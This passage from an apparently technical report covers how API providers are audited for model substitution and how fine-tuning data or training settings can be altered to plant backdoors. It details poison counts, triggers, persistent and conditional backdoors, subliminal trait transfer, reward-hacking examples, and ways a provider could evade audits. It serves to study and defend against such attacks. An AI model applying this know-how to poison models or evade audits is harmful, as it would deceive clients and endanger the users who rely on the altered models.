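In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. They compared every endpoint with both the full-precision weights and a 16-bit version, and counted it as different only if it differed from both. They set the false-alarm rate at 1%, repeated each test ten times and flagged an endpoint if at least half of the repetitions failed. For the smaller models they added programming tasks and general instructions. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

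Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed: all four at Perplexity, three at Amazon Bedrock, two at Groq, and one each at Fireworks and Replicate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, chance would account for fewer than one of these failures. Every endpoint at Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together. Together was one of only two providers that had disclosed an optimisation likely to change the answers. The optimisation it disclosed was quantization, so a pass does not prove that an endpoint runs the model at full precision.

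The outputs of Perplexity's Llama 3 8B differed from those of Meta's weights about as much as the outputs of GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. The printed samples suggest that the cause may be sampling settings rather than a swapped model. Asked three times to continue the same book citation, Perplexity's endpoint gave the same publisher and year each time, while Meta's weights gave more varied answers. A provider serving the right weights would get this result if it sampled at a lower temperature than the client requested. The client would then have the right model but not the settings it asked for.

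### Unofficial resellers

Resellers have more reason to substitute a model than companies that host it openly. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call *shadow APIs*. These services sell access to proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers do not offer them, and do not document where their answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of them, and four had closed by the time of writing.

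The team audited three of the resellers, which it labels A, E and H, on eight models each. It used a *fingerprinting* tool called LLMmap, which sends a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match to the answers in a library of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) the closest match was not the advertised model:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Reseller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | A, E |
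| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | H |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | A |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | H |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | A, E |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3, dated 0324 | A |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | H |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | A, H |

The team tested the tool on six endpoints it had set up itself, three serving the stated model and three serving a different one. The tool raised false alarms 3% of the time and missed 5% of the swaps. At that false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints serving the stated model would produce less than one mismatch on average, so most of the 11 mismatches probably reflect real differences.

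In four cases, though, the closest match is a larger or newer model than the advertised one, which does not suggest a reseller saving money. Some of these may be old names that now lead to newer models, or the tool may confuse closely related models. The match with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, is also less certain than it looks, because the two "GPT-5" endpoints were further from GLM's entry in the library than any official endpoint was from its own. Their answers did not look like GPT-5's, but GLM may only be the closest match in the library and not the model actually served.

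The largest losses of accuracy appeared at endpoints that passed the fingerprint check. Three resellers' endpoints had the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash, but each answered only about 37% of questions from a US medical licensing exam correctly, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. On a test of legal reasoning, their accuracy was 40 to 43 percentage points lower than that of Google's service. One medical question concerned a patient in labour who is bleeding heavily and asks to leave a hospital that is not equipped for her. Google's endpoint chose the right answer in all three attempts, while all three resellers chose the same wrong answer every time.

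The three resellers' answers agreed with the official ones at almost identical rates, between 49.57% and 49.65%. Three separate substitutions would be unlikely to match so closely. A common supplier or a shared setting, such as a limit on answer length, would explain the match better. The accuracy figures cannot establish the cause, but someone who relied on the medical answers would be equally badly served in each case.

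A test can also miss a real difference. Qwen2.5-7B, the apparent stand-in for GPT-4o mini, scored 42.93% on a set of difficult science questions, against 44.61% for the real model, so a client that tested with those questions would have seen nothing wrong. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, at 3.33% against 14.44%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also ran Gao and colleagues' test on competition mathematics and found no significant difference between reseller A's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the official one, even though reseller A's accuracy was 40 points lower. A test may find no difference because it has too little data.

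### Asking for a single word

When asked to choose at random, language models favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. For a random number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 5 mostly returns 47, Llama 3.3 favours 53, and Qwen3-Max returned 42 in all 30 attempts. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) used such biases to compare 165 models available through OpenRouter. The test has ten tasks, such as naming a random city or flipping a coin, in four languages. The survey took 326,047 requests and cost $34.44.

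The method has an *equal error rate* of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of substituted ones. This is good for such a cheap test but too high to support an accusation, so the method works better as a first screening. If 50 endpoints in 1,000 were serving the wrong model, the test would flag about 46 of them, along with about 69 endpoints serving the right model, so three in five flags would be false.

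OpenRouter had sent requests for 31 of the models to more than one provider, which allowed 34 comparisons between two providers of the same model. In ten of these (29%), the two providers' answers differed more than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. The largest difference was for Llama 3.2 3B, whose answers from Cloudflare and Parasail differed more than those of two unrelated models usually do. GPT-4 also differed noticeably between Microsoft's Azure and OpenAI. Both companies sell GPT-4 officially, so a different version or configuration is a more plausible explanation than fraud.

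The survey also found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, was as close to an open-weight Qwen model as two samples from a single model usually are to each other. This raises a question about where Palmyra X5 came from, but clients who order it may well be getting exactly the model Writer sells under that name. Bruckner presents all these results as statistical deviations that may have benign causes and accuses nobody of fraud.

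### How many queries an audit needs

A provider can save money with less risk of detection if it diverts only some requests to a cheaper model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) presents IRIS, a test designed for such cases. It requests short random strings from the endpoint and looks for *tells*, answers that would be unusual for the genuine model.

Let ε be the share of requests that the provider diverts and *q* the probability that a diverted request produces a tell. One query then exposes the substitution with probability εq. The probability that *m* queries all fail to expose it is (1 − εq)^m, which is at most e^(−εqm). To keep this below a chosen risk δ of missing the substitution, the auditor needs

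m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

queries, rounded up. In one experiment, a 4-bit copy of a small Qwen model stood in for the 16-bit original and had to produce 16 random bits. The tell rate was 0.42. If the provider diverts 10% of requests and the auditor accepts a 5% risk of missing it, the formula gives ln(20) / (0.1 × 0.42) = 3.00 / 0.042, or 72 queries. The number grows in inverse proportion to both ε and q:

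| Share of requests diverted (ε) | q = 1.00 | q = 0.42 | q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 | 8 | 30 |
| 10% | 30 | 72 | 300 |
| 5% | 60 | 143 | 600 |
| 1% | 300 | 714 | 2,996 |

The tell rate depends on the model and the question. It reached 1.00 for a larger Qwen model with 4 billion weights. When the small model had to name a number from 1 to 100 instead, the rate was only 0.06, too close to the false-alarm level to be useful.

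These figures are a best case because the formula accounts only for missed substitutions, not false alarms. It assumes that a single tell is enough to flag the endpoint, which is reasonable only if the genuine model almost never produces one. To keep the risk of a false alarm below 5% over 72 queries, the genuine model's tell rate must be below about 1 in 1,440. Confirming a rate that low would require more than 4,000 answers from the trusted copy without a single tell.

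In the experiment with the small Qwen model, the tolerated tell rate for the genuine model was about 5%. At that rate, an honest endpoint would produce at least one tell in 72 queries more than 97% of the time. The auditor would therefore have to count the tells and decide whether their rate is 5%, as at an honest endpoint, or 8.7%, as at one that diverts a tenth of its requests. By a standard approximation, this takes about 500 queries if the auditor accepts a 5% risk of each kind of error, and about 1,750 if the provider diverts only 5% of requests. Halving ε now multiplies the number of queries by three and a half instead of two.

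A larger trial confirms that small diversions are hard to detect. Zhang, Zhang and Qin mixed real answers from 17 commercial and open models to imitate a provider that diverts some requests to another model, then ran a counting test with 80 queries. Among pairs of models distinct enough to test, it detected diversions of 30% of requests 85% of the time, 10% of requests 30% of the time, and 5% of requests 11% of the time. But 80 queries cost very little, and an auditor who can afford several hundred could detect small diversions much more reliably.

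They also compared providers that openly serve the same open-weight model. Of 15 pairs of providers, 14 gave distinguishable answers, which the researchers attribute to differences in quantization and low-level software. If nearly every pair differs, a difference is very weak evidence that either provider is cheating.

### Honest endpoints that fail

Hidden system prompts also cause false accusations of model substitution. Many providers put their own instructions or formatting around a client's request, which changes the wording of the answers even if the weights are untouched. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured this effect on five open-weight models. They compared each model with itself after adding a single space as the system prompt, then a short sentence, then about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. Every alarm was false because the weights never changed.

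Gao and colleagues' test raised a false alarm in 10 of the 15 cases (67%). A newer test, which ranks each answer from the endpoint among 100 answers from the trusted copy, raised one in 8 (53%). For three of the five models, the single space alone made Gao and colleagues' test fail. In a check of 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, 44% had token counts that did not match the model's official template. Hidden instructions did not explain most of these mismatches. Nine endpoints consistently reported extra tokens, and five of those reported only one extra token.

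Wang and colleagues' own test, AgentProv, compares models by their actions instead of their wording. It offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to send an email, and records which one the model picks. Small changes to the prompt rarely affect this choice. The test told apart all 630 pairs of different models and raised a false alarm in 1 of the 15 hidden-prompt cases. On nine live endpoints, it accepted seven while Gao and colleagues' test accepted one, but nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

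AgentProv's tolerance causes it to miss some real changes. In one trial it failed to detect that a cheaper GPT model was answering 60% of the requests, and it also accepted a 4-bit copy of a Qwen model. The seller that Dragos caught adding a hidden prompt of about 1,000 tokens to every request had altered the service, regardless of which model it ran. An auditor checking whether the weights are right should ignore such additions, but a client who cares about what its users read may prefer the more sensitive test.

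In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) try to detect partial substitution while allowing for honest variation. The auditor needs the weights of the claimed model, but not those of the suspected substitute. For each token in an answer, the auditor calculates the surprisal (negative log probability) under the claimed model and subtracts the average surprisal expected under that model at that point. The auditor then adds up these differences and divides the total by its expected spread, which gives each answer a score in standard deviations.

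A legitimate change of temperature raises or lowers the scores of the whole batch. The test therefore finds the temperature at which the scores average about zero, and counts the answers that still score above 3. To set the threshold, it applies the same procedure to answers that the claimed model generates under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, including different temperatures, a default system prompt and repetition penalties. The threshold must be at least the highest count from any of these configurations. For longer answers from one Qwen model, the threshold was 5 out of 200, so the test flags an endpoint if six or more answers score above 3. If the provider diverts 10% of requests to a substitute model, about 20 of the 200 answers come from that model.

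Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 endpoints that they had classed as honest from the providers' descriptions and a short check of whether the endpoint obeyed the temperature setting. The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% at any of them. They then mixed in real answers from other models to simulate a 10% substitution, with 200 requests per audit. These were the detection rates:

| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
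|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's platform | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

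The detection rate was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 settings, with less than 16 cents in fees and a few minutes on a graphics processor. When their thresholds had to allow for the same legitimate configurations, Gao and colleagues' test and the ranking test detected none of the 10% substitutions they were tried on. These results are the best answer so far to the objection about false accusations.

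The three weak results all involve the previous release of the same model. With longer answers, the test detected that release 69% of the time when one provider served it and never when it came from the developer's own platform. The detection rate evidently depends on both the substitute model and how the provider serves it. A provider that kept using an older release for a tenth of its traffic might go undetected for a long time.

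The test also has to treat some changes as legitimate. It counts endpoints with 8-bit weights as honest, so an auditor cannot use it to enforce a contract that promises 16-bit weights. In 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with longer ones, it flagged an endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt. An auditor therefore has to read the provider's documentation before making an accusation.

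### Changes the tests do not reach

Even a reliable difference does not show who caused it or why. The direction of the change offers a clue, because a consistent shift towards cheaper models is easier to explain as cost-cutting than as an accident. Someone has to examine the provider's records to reach a firmer conclusion.

A provider that recognises an audit can also serve the genuine model to the auditor and a cheaper one to everyone else. Bruckner expects one-word questions to blend in with ordinary traffic, but Zhang, Zhang and Qin found that a simple text classifier picked out all 13 openly worded requests for random output and three of four disguised ones. Auditors can respond by keeping their questions private and changing them often. When Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one on 48 of their tool-choice questions, it passed on those questions but failed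 on 12 it had not seen.

A router can rewrite only certain answers without changing the model. The risk is greatest with coding agents, programs that run commands a model writes. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes how a router could replace the software package in an installation command with a malicious one that has a similar name. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites measurements by Liu and colleagues, who found malicious routers in operation that can manipulate such commands or steal secrets. An audit that asks for random numbers or continuations of Wikipedia articles would miss a router that changes only installation commands, no matter how many queries it sent, because q in the IRIS formula would be zero.

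The same applies to small edits to the weights, such as the one behind the refusal-stripped copy at Prime Intellect. The fine-tuning result from Gao and colleagues gives some hope that a general test would detect such an edit, since training on code also changed how the model continued Wikipedia articles. But fine-tuning usually adjusts weights throughout a model, and an edit aimed at a single behaviour might disturb the rest much less. The substitutes in API-TAIL's trials were all separate models or earlier releases, so its detection rates are weak evidence of how well it would detect edited copies. It is safer to test the behaviour that matters, such as refusal in the Prime Intellect case. That works only if the auditor knows what to look for, and later mathematical results show that for some backdoors no test of behaviour is enough.

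All these audits also depend on a trusted copy, which exists for Llama or GPT-5 but often not for a model that a provider has fine-tuned for one client. If the provider keeps the weights, the insurer can compare its assistant only with the assistant's own earlier answers. Gao and colleagues suggest this kind of comparison for tracking an endpoint over time, and it could reveal a later swap. But if the provider had cut the training short, started from a weaker base model or trained on altered data, the earlier answers would come from the same faulty model, so the comparison would not reveal the fault.

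## Experiments on altered fine-tuning data

To study altered fine-tuning data, researchers train the same model twice, once on the original data and once on an altered version. They measure how many altered examples it takes to change the model and how much the change shows in its ordinary answers. A client cannot make this comparison, because a fine-tuned model's answers don't reveal how it would have behaved if the provider had used the right data.

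### How a model learns a hidden condition

Suppose somebody adds 100 examples to the insurer's 10,000. Each new example contains a particular phrase and an answer recommending the same repair company. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss over the whole set. A model that recommended the company to everyone would do badly on the original examples, and one that never recommended it would do badly on the new ones, so the loss is lowest if the model recommends the company only when the phrase appears. Fine-tuning teaches useful conditional behavior in the same way, such as replying in French to customers who write in French.

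The client's examples help to hide the backdoor because they train the model to behave normally when the trigger phrase is missing. Researchers usually report the *success rate*, the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the altered behaviour, alongside the model's accuracy on *clean* inputs, which don't contain the trigger.

The topic of a question can also trigger a backdoor. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) cites an earlier attack in which poisoning 0.1% of the training data raised the share of negative answers from 0% to 40%. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that users activate this kind of backdoor by asking about the topic, so the attacker doesn't have to get a secret phrase into their questions.

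### What a provider can do that an outsider cannot

Research on the threat from outsourced training dates back to *BadNets* (2017), in which Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained image classifiers that worked normally except on images carrying a chosen mark.

Many later experiments assume a weaker attacker. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), the attacker is an outside supplier who contributes a small fraction of the fine-tuning data. The supplier cannot change the model, the training process or the hyperparameters, and has no access to the questions users later ask.

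A provider has none of these limits, and an employee with enough access has few of them. Either can read the whole dataset, write additions that match its style, train several versions of the model and deliver the one that scores best on ordinary tests. If the provider also serves the model, it can insert the trigger into a user's question. Adding 100 examples to a dataset of 10,000 lengthens training by only about 1%, and the provider can leave the extra examples off the bill.

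An employee at the provider can also remove the evidence by deleting the added data after training, as in the example from Jin and colleagues. Only a record of the training run could then expose the change, which is why some verification systems replay sampled training steps. Data added by an outsider, however, stays in the client's file, where somebody may find it years later.

### A near-constant number of examples

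Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that a large dataset mostly does not dilute the effect of a small number of bad examples. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text.

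The team also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, using datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The success rate again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the dataset. One model, trained on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that included the trigger. It refused all harmful requests without a trigger and 93% of those with a similar but incorrect one.

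Souly and colleagues compared this model with the original and with a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples without any poison. They used 100 questions from each of four tests:

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned, no poison | Fine-tuned, 100 poisoned examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Easy (school science), correct | 95% | 50% | 75% |
| ARC Challenge (harder science), correct | 84% | 41% | 54% |
| PIQA (everyday physics), correct | 76% | 58% | 69% |
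| XSTest (harmless requests that look harmful), refused | 6% | 29% | 39% |

Fine-tuning on the unaltered data lowered the model's accuracy more than fine-tuning on the poisoned data did. Souly and colleagues suspect this is because the poisoned dataset was more varied, and attribute part of the drop to the lack of multiple-choice questions in the training examples. A client who saw accuracy fall after fine-tuning would have had no reason to suspect poisoning. The extra refusals on XSTest may be a sign of poisoning, but a ten-point gap on 100 questions could easily be chance.

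Poisoned fine-tuning data sometimes changes a model's ordinary behaviour. *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares poisoned models with cleanly fine-tuned ones. The difference in accuracy was mostly around zero on three general tests, but ranged from about −7.5 to +10 points on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A difference that large is noticeable only by comparison with the cleanly trained model, which a client whose job the provider has altered does not have.

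Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. In one experiment, poisoned examples taught the model to answer in German after a trigger. It took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to raise the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total. In the largest dataset, that is less than 0.1% of the examples.

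The learning rate affected the number of poisoned examples needed more than the amount of clean data did. With 1,000 examples in total, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples at a learning-rate multiplier of 1 but only 20 at a multiplier of 16. An outsider has to guess the multiplier and add enough poisoned examples to succeed even if it is low, whereas the provider controls the base learning rate that the multiplier scales.

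### Backdoors after further training

When a client returns every few months to fine-tune its model on new data, the extra training often removes any backdoor. Souly and colleagues further trained two of the GPT-3.5-turbo models that switched to German, and 100 German questions with English answers brought the backdoor's success rate below 30%. But these examples directly targeted the altered behaviour, and a client unaware of the backdoor would not have known to write them. In the Llama experiments, ordinary clean data brought the success rate close to zero, but only after about 100,000 examples.

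*Broadening the Backdoor Basin* offers an explanation for why normal fine-tuning can remove a backdoor. Conventional training leaves the backdoor in a narrow region of the model's possible weights, and the small changes made by fine-tuning can move the model out of that region. The paper also presents a method for widening the region so that the backdoor survives fine-tuning.

Cui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, reached a similar result by another route. They poisoned three small models on a task in which the model classes film reviews as positive or negative. With the trigger, the model was supposed to decline to answer. They used 2,000 poisoned examples, or 40% of the data, which is far more than an outside supplier could expect to contribute. Next they trained each model on clean reviews, as a cautious client might, and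 then on programming and mathematics. These are the success rates for the two larger models:

| Model | Backdoor | At first | After clean reviews | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Ordinary | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Persistent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Ordinary | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Persistent | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A backdoor persists when its examples push the model's weights in a similar direction to the clean task's examples, because the client's own training then keeps reinforcing it. If the directions are unrelated, that training gradually removes the backdoor. On a scale where 1 means identical directions, the ordinary backdoor scored 0.20 and the persistent one 0.60.

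The 100% figures in the last column come from a round in which the researchers mixed 2,000 clean film reviews into the new data, a common way to stop a model from forgetting an old task. Without the reviews, the success rate in the Qwen model fell to 67%. The attack also preserved accuracy better in Llama than in Qwen. After the last round, the Qwen model with the persistent backdoor solved 41% of the mathematics problems, compared with 59% for a model that had never been poisoned. A client with a trusted model to compare against would have noticed the difference.

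Most other backdoors probably fall between these extremes. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes a backdoor that reveals the client's system prompt when the input reaches a certain length, so there is no suspicious phrase to search for. After the researchers retrained the model to sort news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40% of the time. The model's accuracy was 91.55%, compared with 91.68% for a model retrained from a clean start.

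Cui and colleagues also tried a detector that examines a model's internal activity. It flagged 99% of the inputs containing the trigger and 10% of clean ones. A provider could run it on a base model downloaded from a public library. A client without the weights could not run it and would have to ask the suspected provider to do so.

### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

Altered examples can change a model without any trigger. In 2025 Betley and colleagues described *emergent misalignment*, in which models trained on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. If someone at the provider added such examples to the insurer's file, the assistant might still handle claims correctly but give dangerous advice to a customer who mentioned feeling desperate.

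The effect varies between questions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. They also tried different learning schedules for one narrow task, but none produced a strong run that learned the task equally well and stayed better aligned in general. An honest provider that unknowingly received bad examples could therefore not count on careful settings to contain the damage.

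Without a trigger, this kind of misbehaviour should be easier to detect than a backdoor, as long as the client asks about more than its own product. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that three common remedies can hide the misbehaviour instead of removing it. Two of them are mixing good examples in with the bad ones and training the model afterwards on helpful, honest and harmless answers. The third, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the bad examples that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model links the behaviour to the instruction. After each remedy the model could pass standard tests, yet it became as broadly misaligned as an untreated model when a prompt contained cues from the training data.

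The first remedy is a particular problem for clients. If somebody adds bad examples to a client's fine-tuning data, the client's own good examples dilute them, and the resulting model may misbehave only in certain contexts, even if nobody planned a trigger.

### Traits passed on through harmless-looking data

A client who obtained the altered file might still find nothing wrong with it. In *subliminal learning*, one model passes a trait to another through data that has no visible connection with the trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues first reported the effect in 2025 and described it in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (2026). They gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as broad misalignment or a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers picked up the trait. The two models generally have to start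 from the same weights, but a provider can easily arrange this because it already has the base model it is about to fine-tune.

Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues in its title that the effect depends on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It also notes that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models through OpenAI's service, whose training method is undisclosed.

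Later experiments only partly support the title. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) passed on a trait through numbers with LoRA at every size they tried, and also by training all of a model's weights. But in most runs that trained all the weights, the trait disappeared in later epochs. The *optimizer*, the rule that turns each batch's errors into changes to the weights, had a larger effect. With one simple optimizer and LoRA, the student never showed the trait. The provider chooses the optimizer and the form of training, and the client often knows neither.

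### When clean data strengthens the poison

Clarke and colleagues combined hidden signals with a trigger. They told a teacher model to reply only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a student model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists, written for users with other names or none. A student trained on the combined set answered 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael in German, and none of the prompts that did not.

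They call this *homeopathic learning*, because diluting the poison makes it stronger. Two of their other experiments involved no hidden signals. In one, the altered examples used outdated names for birds, which gave the model the manner of a nineteenth-century writer. In the other, a small image classifier learned from digits with a white patch and the wrong label, and the researchers tested the patch on digits that they had never mislabelled. In all three cases the success rate rose steeply once there was clean data to compare with:

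| Altered behaviour | Altered examples | Success rate, no clean examples added | Clean examples added | Success rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German answers (Qwen3-8B) | 5,000 | 0% | 100,000 | 72.0% |
| Nineteenth-century manner (Qwen3-8B) | 600 | 8.1% | 20,000 | 71.9% |
| Misread digits (image classifier) | 500 | 9.8% | 9,000 | 60.5% |

If every training example contains both a request for numbers and the name Michael, the student cannot tell which of them goes with the trait. It links the trait mainly to the request, which is the more prominent feature, and so shows nothing in an ordinary conversation. Clean examples contain the same request without the trait, which leaves the name as the only explanation. Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple statistical model. The fraction of the teacher's trait that the student shows after the trigger is

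L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here n_p is the number of poisoned examples, n_c is the number of clean ones, and q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the trigger. The researchers chose a = 50 and c = 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind gives L = 1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015), or about 76%. The formula reproduces the general shape of the results, but it does not explain why a very large number of poisoned examples sometimes works without clean data.

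Unrelated data does not have this effect in the number experiment. When the researchers replaced all the clean lists with general instructions, the German answers disappeared. An outside poisoner cannot be sure what the rest of the dataset will contain, but a provider can read the client's file, which is full of clean examples of the right kind.

These results seem to contradict those of Souly and colleagues, who found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. The likely reason is that their fine-tuning sets already contained clean examples that contrasted with the poisoned ones, so adding more ordinary data made little difference. In the experiments on harmful requests, each set included one refused request without the trigger for every poisoned example. In the German experiments, the clean examples were ordinary questions with English answers, and even the smallest sets had hundreds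 of them.

The finding undermines one natural way to investigate a suspicious batch of examples, training a model on that batch alone. Clarke and colleagues show the danger with examples of *reward hacking*, in which an assistant games the test it is supposed to pass. Each example carried an inoculation prompt. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. When the examples made up 20% of a set of 970, the rate rose to 15.7%. Under an ordinary prompt it stayed at 4.5%, so a standard safety test would also have missed the change. These are the highest rates each run reached, and most answers were still harmless.

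### Examples that the provider leaves out

A provider can also change what a model learns by skipping some of the client's examples, a form of under-training. The client's stored file stays intact, so the provider has nothing to delete afterwards.

The most worrying examples to omit would be *safety examples*, which teach the model when to refuse or hand over to a human. They matter because fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when the training data is harmless, as Qi and colleagues pointed out in 2023. If 100 of the insurer's 10,000 examples show the assistant passing distressed customers to staff, skipping them would save the provider only 1% of the computation, so saving money is an unlikely motive. A badly designed filter that removed every example mentioning self-harm could do the same damage by accident.

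We lack direct evidence of what happens when safety examples are dropped from training data, because poisoning experiments add or change examples instead. The nearest measurement comes from Cui and colleagues' last round of training. The Qwen model classified 87.8% of film reviews correctly when the 2,000 reviews were mixed into the training data, but only 80.8% when they were left out. Leaving them out made the model lose part of a skill it had already learned. Refusals may fade faster or more slowly than this skill did.

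The client's one advantage here is that it knows which examples it supplied, and so what to test. If the assistant should hand over 95% of distressed customers but the incomplete model hands over only 60%, testing each version on 30 conversations would normally show the difference. Even without a properly trained version for comparison, the client would have reason to complain about a rate of 60%.

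### From the laboratory to a commercial service

Most of these experiments used open models with at most 8 billion weights, and it is unclear how the results change with size. Souly and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that larger models are more susceptible to poisoning. In Cui and colleagues' tests, the ordinary backdoor worked every time in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights but less than half the time in one with 1.5 billion. That range is too narrow to predict much about the models that companies rent.

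Souly and colleagues also chose behaviours that are simple and easy to measure, such as switching to German, producing gibberish or declining to answer. Teaching a model to slightly favour one repair company, and to express this differently in every conversation, might take more examples. The researchers leave open whether the number of examples needed grows with the complexity of the behaviour. Experiments with medical misinformation are closer to the harm a user might suffer.

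Few experiments have used a commercial service, and those described here used GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which newer models have overtaken. OpenAI evidently accepted Souly and colleagues' harmful examples, since the training runs finished. GPT-3.5-turbo needed more examples than Llama to learn the harmful behaviour, and the team could not determine why without knowing how OpenAI trains its models. A provider's filters may catch more such examples today, but they are less likely to catch number sequences or outdated bird names, which contain nothing harmful. Clarke and colleagues cite work showing that content filtering is unreliable against hidden signals.

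Filters offer much less protection if the provider alters the data, because they check what clients upload and an employee may be able to add examples after that check. The experiments through OpenAI's service probably underestimate what such an employee could do, because the researchers had to work as customers and could not see the training method or choose the actual learning rate. An employee would still have to get past the provider's internal controls, which none of these experiments tested.

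## Experiments on altered training settings

A provider can leave the client's file untouched and still deliver a different model by changing how it trains. Fine-tuning repeats one small calculation hundreds or thousands of times:

θ_new = θ_old − η × g

Here θ is the weights, η is the learning rate and g is the *gradient*, which measures how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. Subtracting η × g moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The training software averages g over the examples in one batch. If a weight is 0.500, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.500 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.480.

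| Setting | Role in the update | What a provider could gain by changing it | What the client sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of steps | How often the update repeats | Less computation | The reported epochs, perhaps a suspiciously quick job |
| Learning rate | How far each update moves the weights | A loss that falls in fewer steps | The multiplier it chose, but not the base rate |
| Batch size | How many examples g averages | Less memory (small batches) or better use of the chips (large ones) | The reported value |
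| Order of examples | Which gradient comes first | No saving, but a way to sabotage the model | Nothing |
| Numerical precision | How coarsely the software rounds | Less memory and time | Nothing |
| Loss function | What the gradient aims at | No saving, but a way to add a hidden goal | A loss figure from the provider's software |
| Starting checkpoint | The first θ | A cheaper model, or one that already contains a backdoor | The name of the base model |

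### Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning

Even honest fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, so a client needs to know how much loss is normal before it can blame altered settings. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained two models for one epoch on Alpaca and Dolly, public collections of everyday instructions and answers. They then sent each model 330 requests that Meta's or OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and these are the shares that received a 5:

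| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

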